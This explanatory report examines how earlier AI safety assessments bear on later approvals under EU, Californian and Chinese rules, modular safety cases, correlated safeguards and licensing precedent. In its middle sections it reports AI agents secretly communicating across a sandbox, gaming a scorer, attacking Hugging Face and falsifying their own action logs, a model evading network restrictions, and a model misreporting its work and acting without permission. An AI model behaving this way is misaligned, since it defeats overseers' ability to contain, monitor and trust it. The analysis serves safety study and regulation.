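METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and includes everything the developer later builds from that run. The public launch is therefore a later event in the same lifecycle, and further training or a new name does not by itself create a new model.

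The developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the original justification. Examples include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. Better test methods can also be a reason to update, so AISI's harder December test of Astra might have required one.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to do so. OpenAI added always-on agents to Astra less than four weeks after launch. The first rule probably applies to them if they materially changed what the model could do, because the Code gives access to additional tools as an example of such a change.

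Which deadline applies is less clear when a developer offers an otherwise unchanged model to many more people. The better reading seems to be that the developer must assess the launch before it happens. The Code gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, and treats models with different safety measures as different versions. Ending a partner stage therefore removes a safeguard on which the developer's first assessment may have relied. The developer could still argue that it has not changed the model and may update the report afterwards.

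For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report every six months. It can skip an update if nothing has changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's Code lets a developer rely partly on the assessment of an earlier model, called the safe reference model. The developer has to make the comparison separately for each risk:

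1. It chooses a reference model. This model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have received its report. The developer must know the model well enough to make the comparison, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.
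2. It checks that the new model does not create any materially different scenario in which the harm could happen.
3. It compares scores on short benchmarks, both for general ability and for the ability behind the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
4. It checks for any other known difference, for instance in the safeguards or in the model's tendencies, that could materially increase the risk.

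The developer must leave a wide enough margin for errors in measurement and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

If a model passes for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to get an outside evaluation of that risk or give outsiders access to the model after release to study it. If the model passes for every risk, the six-monthly updates stop too. The developer may also not have to publish a summary of its model report, but it must still send the report itself to the AI Office and explain in it how the model meets each condition.

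The rule makes sense for smaller or older types of model. If a company releases a cheaper version that is worse at everything, repeating the full outside tests would take evaluators' time and probably teach them little. The rule could not have exempted Astra from outside hacking tests because of the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, since Astra was much better at hacking.

The second condition is the obstacle for the model first released to thirty firms. The public version has the same weights and more filters, so it would pass the comparison of scores and have stronger safeguards. But it would be open to strangers who want to misuse it. If the first assessment relied on careful selection of customers, misuse by strangers is a materially different scenario, and the developer cannot claim the exemption for that risk.

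The main weakness is that the AI Office must have received the reference model's report but need not have agreed with it, so a developer's own favourable judgement can support a lighter assessment of the next model. A model that was on the market before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment under the Code.

A developer might also try to use each new model as the reference for the next. If ten successive models each scored 2% higher than the one before, the last would score about 22% higher than the original reference model (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), although each step looked minor. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but a reference model must have completed the *full* assessment, and the Code elsewhere describes a model that uses the exemption as having skipped parts of it. On that reading, such a model cannot be a reference for another, and every new model that uses the exemption must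 be compared with one that completed the full assessment.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if it proves more dangerous than its developer thought. The newer model's developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time unless the developer's other duties or the Commission require otherwise.

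### The Commission's powers

The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the AI Act requires each request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. These fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

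The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the introduction to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may demand the weights, the source code and any level of access that the developer's own employees have, whereas METR and Apollo have to negotiate for their access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

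Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

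In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before it opens formal proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The two conditions will often be met together, because a developer that releases a model with unacceptable risks has probably broken its duties. An initial finding of a breach would give the developer more to contest than Anthropic got from the American directive of 12 June.

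The declaration that there are no further grounds for action is the closest these rules come to an official sign-off, but the Commission can reopen a case it has closed without a fine if the developer breaks its commitments, if the information was incomplete or misleading, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The list of grounds begins with "including", so there may be others. If the Commission had closed a case about the thirty firms' model and the developer then opened the model to the public, the change in risk could well justify reopening the case.

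### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish all of this in an ordinary system card.

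No state official has to approve the report. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. California still has to settle practical questions, such as how detailed the companies' safety frameworks should be.

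Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it gives the model to outside firms for their own use, but not when it gives the model to evaluators mainly for testing. The developer would therefore have to issue a report before the thirty firms started work. It would have to issue another at the public launch only if the public version were "substantially modified", which the statute does not define. A developer that kept the same weights and only switched the filters back on might argue that its first report was enough, even though the model had gone from thirty firms to millions of people.

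California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons for the change. The developer's first report does not limit what California can do later, but SB 53 itself does not give the state power to order a model off the market.

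Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois measure is SB 315, and New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Under the ban, the developer would still have been the first to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable, but the state could have challenged the release itself as well as the paperwork.

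SB 53 doesn't protect a developer merely because an outside evaluator was satisfied with its model. Another California bill, SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so developers would need to check the final wording before relying on that protection. Even under the original bill, a certificate would not have obliged the state to accept the developer's next release.

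AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register can help developers find auditors and make bad ones easier to expose, but an auditor's registration is not evidence that any particular model is safe.

### Proposals in California and Congress

Proposals made in California in November 2026 would introduce independent monitors and emergency shutdowns, but they are not law. An emergency shutdown power would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which lets the state penalise a developer but not stop sales of the model. Its effect would depend largely on who could use it and what evidence they would need.

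US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been revising the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Developers would have to report more about safety incidents. They would also face audits and have to disclose information about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to create more advanced AI with little human involvement. None of these reported changes would make a developer wait for the government's permission.

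At the start of December, Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may improve its chances. Lau and colleagues also mention a business group, the Leadership Now Project, that wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

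### China's filing before launch

China's 2023 Interim Measures cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that public-facing services must undergo a security assessment and be listed on the Cyberspace Administration of China's official registers. Formally this is a filing, but in practice a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can launch. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and at first gave it to invited testers. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it.

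The Measures do not apply to research or internal use if the company offers nothing to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without this review. The review could come too late to address the dangers that Stix and colleagues describe, such as a model that covertly works against its developer.

The review also concentrates on different risks. Carvao describes the Chinese system as closely tied to information control and content restrictions. TC260-003, a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets out what providers should test. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to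 answer. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass these tests.

A provider must also amend its algorithm filing when the registered details change. Regulators can order a provider to suspend the service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious.

Some Chinese experts and companies support a broader approach. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to roll back or shut down the system. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, among others, but the report does not represent any government's position. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for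 controlling deployment.

### What an earlier assessment changes

| | EU, for signatories of the Code | California, SB 53 | China, public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Full risk assessment and a model report | Published transparency report | Security assessment and filing |
| **Who must say yes** | The developer | The developer | The regulator, in practice |
| **What an update triggers** | A new assessment if it undermines the old justification | A new report if the model is "substantially modified" | A change to the filing if registered details change |
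| **Who can restrict the model later** | The Commission | Nobody under SB 53 itself | Regulators |

Only China's regime grants approval in the strict sense. That approval covers a public service and gives little information about the underlying model's dangerous abilities. SB 53 is a disclosure law, and the New York and Illinois frameworks follow its general approach. The EU requires more than disclosure, because a developer that has signed the Code must not proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable in its own assessment. But the Commission does not give permission, and it can intervene without first withdrawing an approval.

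The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule is the clearest case in which an earlier assessment legally affects a later one. The Commission can still test, restrict or withdraw the later model, but it may have less evidence to act on, because the developer can skip the outside evaluation that might have revealed a problem.

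## Whether approved parts make an acceptable whole

When the developer in the imagined case asks for a public launch, it can argue that the launch only combines parts the regulator has already accepted. The regulator accepted the evidence about the model's weights before it cleared the thirty firms, and it has since read favourable reports on the filters for the public version.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

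1. Reviewers found each part safe.
2. No part has changed since then.
3. The system will run in the setting that the reviewers assumed.
4. Combining the parts creates no new hazard.

If all four premises are true, it seems to follow that the whole system is safe, and the early approval would logically constrain the later one. In practice, any of them can seem true but be false.

### What can go wrong with each premise

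"Safe" usually means that a reviewer thinks the risk is probably low enough. Suppose the regulator accepts a claim about a part once it is 95% sure the claim is true, and the system has ten parts. If the ten claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be as low as 50% or as high as 95%. The regulator can therefore accept every part and still seriously doubt the whole. Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. Small risks also add up. If each of ten parts has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance for the whole system could be nearly one in 100.

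When a developer updates a part, it is no longer the part that was approved, and the new version may be worse. According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, which Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it would press ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI's own tests caught both problems, but a regulator who assumed the new version was at least as safe as the old one would have missed them.

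The setting can change even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. A model that works persistently on one problem has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

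Hazards that arise only when parts are combined are the hardest to rule out, because someone who reviews the parts separately never sees them work together. An assistant is fairly harmless if it can read a company's email but cannot send anything, or if it can send messages but never sees anything confidential. An assistant that can both read the email and send messages might leak the company's secrets to a stranger who emails it the right instructions.

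Some safety goals make sense only for a whole system. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Nobody can check this goal by examining one sensor or filter, because it concerns what the rest of the system does when that part fails.

### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Computer scientists have a strict method for reasoning from parts to wholes, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Cliff Jones, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy developed early versions of it around 1981, for programs whose components run at the same time and affect one another. For each component, an engineer states a guarantee, which is what the component will do, and an assumption, which is what must be true of its surroundings for it to do so.

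The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, meaning that component M delivers guarantee G wherever assumption A holds. If A is false, the statement remains true but tells the engineer nothing about what M will do. Components can then be linked by a simple rule:

From ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, infer ⟨A⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩

The symbol ∥ means that the two components run together. In the imagined case, M₁ could be the sign-up system, which admits only vetted employees (B) as long as the thirty firms promptly report who has left (A). M₂ could be the model with its hacking filters removed, which is not seriously misused (G) as long as only vetted employees use it (B). Together, these two claims imply that the partner release avoids serious misuse as long as the firms promptly report who has left.

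The public launch removes the sign-up system, so nothing guarantees B any longer. The regulator's finding about the model is still true, because it only applied to vetted users. The regulator can stand by that finding and refuse the launch without contradiction. To win approval, the developer needs to argue instead that the filtered model avoids serious misuse whoever is using it.

Safeguards can also depend on each other in a circle. The team that builds a filter may tolerate some misses because it expects the monitors to catch them, while the monitoring team tolerates slow responses because it expects the filter to keep incidents rare. Each team's decision is reasonable only if the other team's safeguard works well. In verification, such circular arguments are valid only under extra conditions, such as a proof that each component keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than the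 others have kept theirs.

Real safeguards often depend on assumptions that their descriptions omit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors raise a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity. This fully protects only against harms that take more than an hour. OpenAI later built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

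### Safety cases and their modules

Safety cases apply the same idea to evidence that is messier than a mathematical proof. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, include the context of deployment in their definition, which makes it part of the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes many types and degrees of deployment, from API access to publishing the weights, so an argument that supports one may give little support to another.

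Engineers divide large safety cases into modules, such as one for the filters and one for account security. Each module lists the claims it supports, the context it assumes and the claims it needs from other modules. A "contract" between modules records which module supplies each claim. When engineers replace a part, they check whether its module still meets the contract. If it does, they can leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

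For example, the module on public misuse might depend on the claim that the filter blocks 99% of weapons questions in every language the product supports. If a new filter does at least as well, the module is still supported. If the new filter works only in English, the module is no longer supported, even though its text hasn't changed.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training continues would start this work much earlier than the usual pre-release review. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical parts:

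- *Alignment training*: developers avoid rewarding cheating, and track how often a model recognises that it is in a test. Beyond certain thresholds, this would block progress.
- *Containment*: developers attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the run, and test every service the model could reach. They keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring*: a live system alerts a person on call and can automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

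Under principles proposed by OpenAI, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI now writes explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to increase capability significantly.

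A veto is stronger than anything the outside evaluators have, but everyone who holds it works for the developer. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so a sound safety case for training would be one module in a larger argument. It would be easier to connect to the rest if developers could trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, as the guidelines propose. Otherwise a model that the developer judged unfit for release could still influence its successor. Zvi was not sure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that following all of them would be a great improvement.

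OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This complexity is a particular problem for modular arguments, because a module written for a weaker model may omit a hazard that only a stronger one creates, and the contract will not cover it either.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars to keep safety cases current. Developers link claims in the safety case to measurable indicators, and software flags the affected parts of the argument when the evidence no longer supports them. The paper demonstrates the method on a safety case template for hacking abilities. For instance, if a case assumed that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed and a new test found 3%, the developer would know at once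 which conclusions to reconsider. This should work well for assumptions written into the case, but it cannot flag a hazard that the case leaves out.

Developers also need a rule for when a new case is due. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. They favour using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more capable without triggering a new case, unless the other evaluations detected the change. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

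### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose an attacker must get past two safeguards, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and tests show that each one misses 1% of attacks. The chance that both miss the same attack is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of attacks. If every attack that fools the first filter also fools the second, the pair still misses 1%, so the second filter adds nothing.

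The share of attacks that gets past two filters often falls between what we would expect if their failures were independent and what we would expect if they missed exactly the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to stop. If one attack in 100 is very skilful, and each filter misses half of these and about 0.5% of the rest, then each filter misses about 1% of attacks overall. Both filters miss a skilful attack a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so the pair misses about 0.25% of all attacks. This is 25 times the 0.01% estimate that assumes independence, even though neither filter's failure causes the other's.

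| How the failures are related | Attacks that pass both | Out of 1 million attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 100 |
| Both struggle with the same skilful attacks | About 0.25% | About 2,500 |
| The same attacks pass both | 1% | 10,000 |

The regulator cannot tell from separate test reports which row applies. Someone has to run the same attacks against both filters and count how many get past both. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 attacks with no joint misses to show with 95% confidence that the pair misses at most 0.01% of attacks. That result would hold only for attacks like those in the test, and real attackers change their methods when they fail.

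An experiment with ordinary software gives good reason to expect safeguards' failures to overlap. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published tests of 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. Over a million test inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI safeguards may have even more in common, because one company often builds them all, sometimes from related models and with similar training data.

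Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, is still worthwhile. OpenAI describes layers that can stop harm, limit it or alert staff when another layer fails. But it warns that monitoring depends on how much a model reveals in its reasoning and actions. A model that becomes deceptive in training weakens two layers at once, because it is less likely to behave well and monitoring is less likely to detect when it doesn't. A safety case that relied on the two layers' separate success rates would then overstate the protection.

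### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents discovered an unintended way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

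Many of the agents had been given impossible exercises by mistake, and they began looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the group. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

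The incident undermines two of the premises. The agents were not in the setting the test designers had assumed, and together they had abilities that none of them had alone. An evaluator who tested a single agent in isolation could have measured its ability correctly and still greatly underestimated what hundreds could do together.

The case also shows how a missing guarantee can go unnoticed. The agents communicated through a shared internal service, which METR understands its makers had not explicitly designed to prevent such communication. Each agent's isolation therefore depended on a property that the service did not guarantee. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they succeeded in places, though only on a small scale. The records therefore would not have been a fully reliable second safeguard.

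The exact counts in METR's account are uncertain. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from their data. But the assumption of isolation would have been false even if only fifty agents had communicated.

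OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and strengthened the isolation of untrusted code. It now also tests the combination directly by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. In September, however, a model in training got around the network restrictions and gained limited internet access, so repairing the known gap had evidently not closed all the others. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

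The same question could arise with the thirty firms' agents. If the agents share any service, a regulator that examined each firm separately has not examined what the agents might do together.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have far more experience approving complicated systems in parts, and the Boeing 737 MAX is their best-known recent failure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down.

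After the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The documentation was so extensive and fragmented that the panel found it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

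MCAS also changed during the approval process. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns, then modified it to act at low speeds as well. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that it had evolved from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments, and it reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without adequately studying whether they still applied. One assumption was that pilots would immediately correct heavy forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way.

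Several groups therefore had incomplete information. Boeing had removed information about MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports the panel's finding that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators. The FAA had also delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff, some of whom reportedly faced undue pressure. In its later review, the FAA (2021) listed two safety issues with MCAS itself: it relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wings to the airflow, and it could repeat its commands.

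The earlier approval mattered because Boeing did not apply for an entirely new type certificate, the official approval of an aircraft's design. In March 2017, the FAA instead issued an amended certificate for the MAX, based on the one for the previous generation of 737. Some of the applicable design rules dated from the original 737's certification in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed areas and the areas they affect comply with the rules, but need not reassess the rest.

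The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. It worked for separate changes, but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how the systems fitted together or how pilots would respond. Someone has to already understand the interactions to decide which areas a change affects. The EU's rules on "similarly safe or safer" models require the same kind of judgement about whether a change creates a new way to cause harm.

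The panel recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, with more work for changes that have a larger effect. It also wanted criteria for when an old design can no longer support a modern safety standard and needs a new certificate. The earlier 737 approvals could have been right and still provided little evidence about the safety of software that the older aircraft did not have.

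### Panels that vote part by part

A group can approve every part of something that most of its members reject as a whole, even if they know exactly how the parts interact. Suppose three commissioners run the imagined regulator. They agree that a public launch is acceptable only if the filters work well enough *and* the developer can stop abuse quickly enough, but they disagree about the evidence.

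| | Do the filters work? | Can the developer stop abuse? | Is the launch acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each commissioner's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. If there were three requirements and each commissioner doubted a different one, every requirement would pass by two votes to one even though no commissioner thought the launch acceptable.

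Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent opinions a group's members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. For connected questions like these, no such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

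A group could avoid the contradiction by letting earlier votes bind later ones. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), List studied what happens then. The three commissioners could reach quite different results from exactly the same opinions:

- If they vote on the filters and then on stopping abuse, they approve both, and must therefore approve the launch.
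- If they vote on the launch first, they reject it. They then approve the filters, and must conclude that the developer cannot stop abuse, although two of them believe it can.
- If they vote on the launch and then on stopping abuse, they reject the launch again but must conclude that the filters do not work.

List proved that under some conditions a group cannot avoid this dependence on order, and that it gives people a chance to manipulate the result. A developer who could choose the order would submit the parts first. Ben could respond by voting against the filters, even though he considers them adequate, because he can see that two approved parts will force through a launch he opposes. The record would then misstate his view of the filters.

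List found that the order of decisions matters only when the decision-maker, whether a person or a group, violates certain standards of rationality. A single official with consistent and unchanging opinions would reach the same decision in any order. The official who accepts every claim at 95% confidence might not, because that rule allows accepting each of ten claims while rejecting the claim that all ten are true.

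The commissioners could vote only on the launch and treat their opinions about the parts as advice. They would reject the launch by two votes to one, but would struggle to explain why, since a majority thinks the filters work and a majority thinks the developer can stop abuse. They could also state from the start that votes on parts are provisional and don't decide the launch. They would then not be bound to approve it, but each early vote would be less useful to a developer who wants to know its chances of approval.

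### When modular review works

Reviewing parts separately is faster because specialists in, for example, chemistry and network security can work at the same time. When a developer improves one filter, the regulator can check that filter without repeating months of biological tests. Separate review also helps people find the cause of a failure, which a single score for the whole system may hide.

No one can test every combination of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 groups of two or more. A regulator that promised to review "the whole system" would still have to choose which interactions to study, and separate reviews of the parts help it choose.

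Aviation offers evidence for this approach as well as against it. Christopher Hart noted that the United States had suffered only one airline passenger fatality in more than ten years, under a certification process that relies heavily on delegated work and on approving changes to existing designs. His panel did not ask the FAA to stop either practice.

Modular review works best when engineers can state exactly what passes between the parts and what each part must do with it. Some parts of an AI system, such as identity checks, spending caps and access logs, meet this condition fairly well. For example, a regulator can specify that an account without an identity check must never reach the less restricted version, and then test that rule. Filters meet the condition only partly, because their measured miss rates depend on which attacks the testers tried.

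A frontier model accepts almost any text and can use many tools, so nobody can fully specify its interface by listing everything it might receive or do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also searched for gaps in the arrangements meant to keep them apart. A faulty aircraft sensor can send bad data to a flight computer, but it does not look for another way to reach the computer. Engineers who specify an interface for a capable agent therefore have to plan for deliberate attempts to get around it, as they would for a human intruder.

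For the public launch, the regulator could reasonably reuse its specialists' findings on identity checks and on the model's raw abilities. It would need new tests of both filters against the same attacks, of the model with every tool the public will get, and of many agents running at once.

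## How licensing law treats early approval: reactors and medicines

Nuclear regulators may approve a reactor's site or unfinished design years before anyone loads fuel, and drug regulators sometimes let companies sell a medicine before they finish the trial meant to prove its benefit. Legislators and courts have therefore had to decide how firmly these early approvals bind the regulator later, and their answers range from hardly at all to quite firmly.

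### Why AI policy writers look to licensing

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat approval requirements for training AI models, publishing their weights and offering them through an API. It takes examples from three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design separately from the right to manufacture it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a medicine from early research to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues permits to build reactors and licences to run them.

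Mark and Scher think that courts would probably allow approval rules for AI even if the constitutional right to free speech protects some of a developer's work, but that Congress would have to pass a law first. They also advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because American governments must follow a fair procedure before they take away something a person is legally entitled to. A company that holds a licence usually has such an entitlement, but one that only hopes for a licence does not. In the imagined case, the developer might be entitled to keep serving the thirty firms but not to launch publicly.

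Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before deployment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a gradual route to a similar system, starting with companies notifying the government of large training runs. He says the nuclear comparison appeals to people because frontier training needs scarce, expensive and visible equipment. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could make capable models without so much computing power.

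Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that the regulated product is hard to define, that nobody understands the possible harms well enough to put probabilities on them, and that the harms can spread beyond the people who use the product. Many companies may also help build and run one AI system. They do not rule out approval regulation, but they think governments should learn from lighter rules and better tests first.

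Any scheme with two approvals also needs a rule about what the first approval settles. American courts faced this question early in the history of nuclear power.

### Building at one's own risk

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Breeder reactors, then a relatively new type, produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, issued a provisional construction permit in August, although its own advisory committee had been noncommittal at best about whether the reactor would be safe. Three labour unions objected, and after long hearings the Commission kept the permit in force. A court of appeals set that decision aside in 1960.

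In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how certain the Atomic Energy Commission had to be at each licensing step. Before allowing construction, the Commission had found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. It had also acknowledged that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. The company was to supply the missing technical information later, and the Commission would have to make a definitive finding about the final design before it allowed the reactor to operate.

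The Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the law clearly provided for separate steps. Reactors were changing quickly, so engineers might solve a problem during construction that had seemed insoluble beforehand. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company could spend a fortune on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged. The majority took this as evidence that a construction permit did not guarantee an operating licence.

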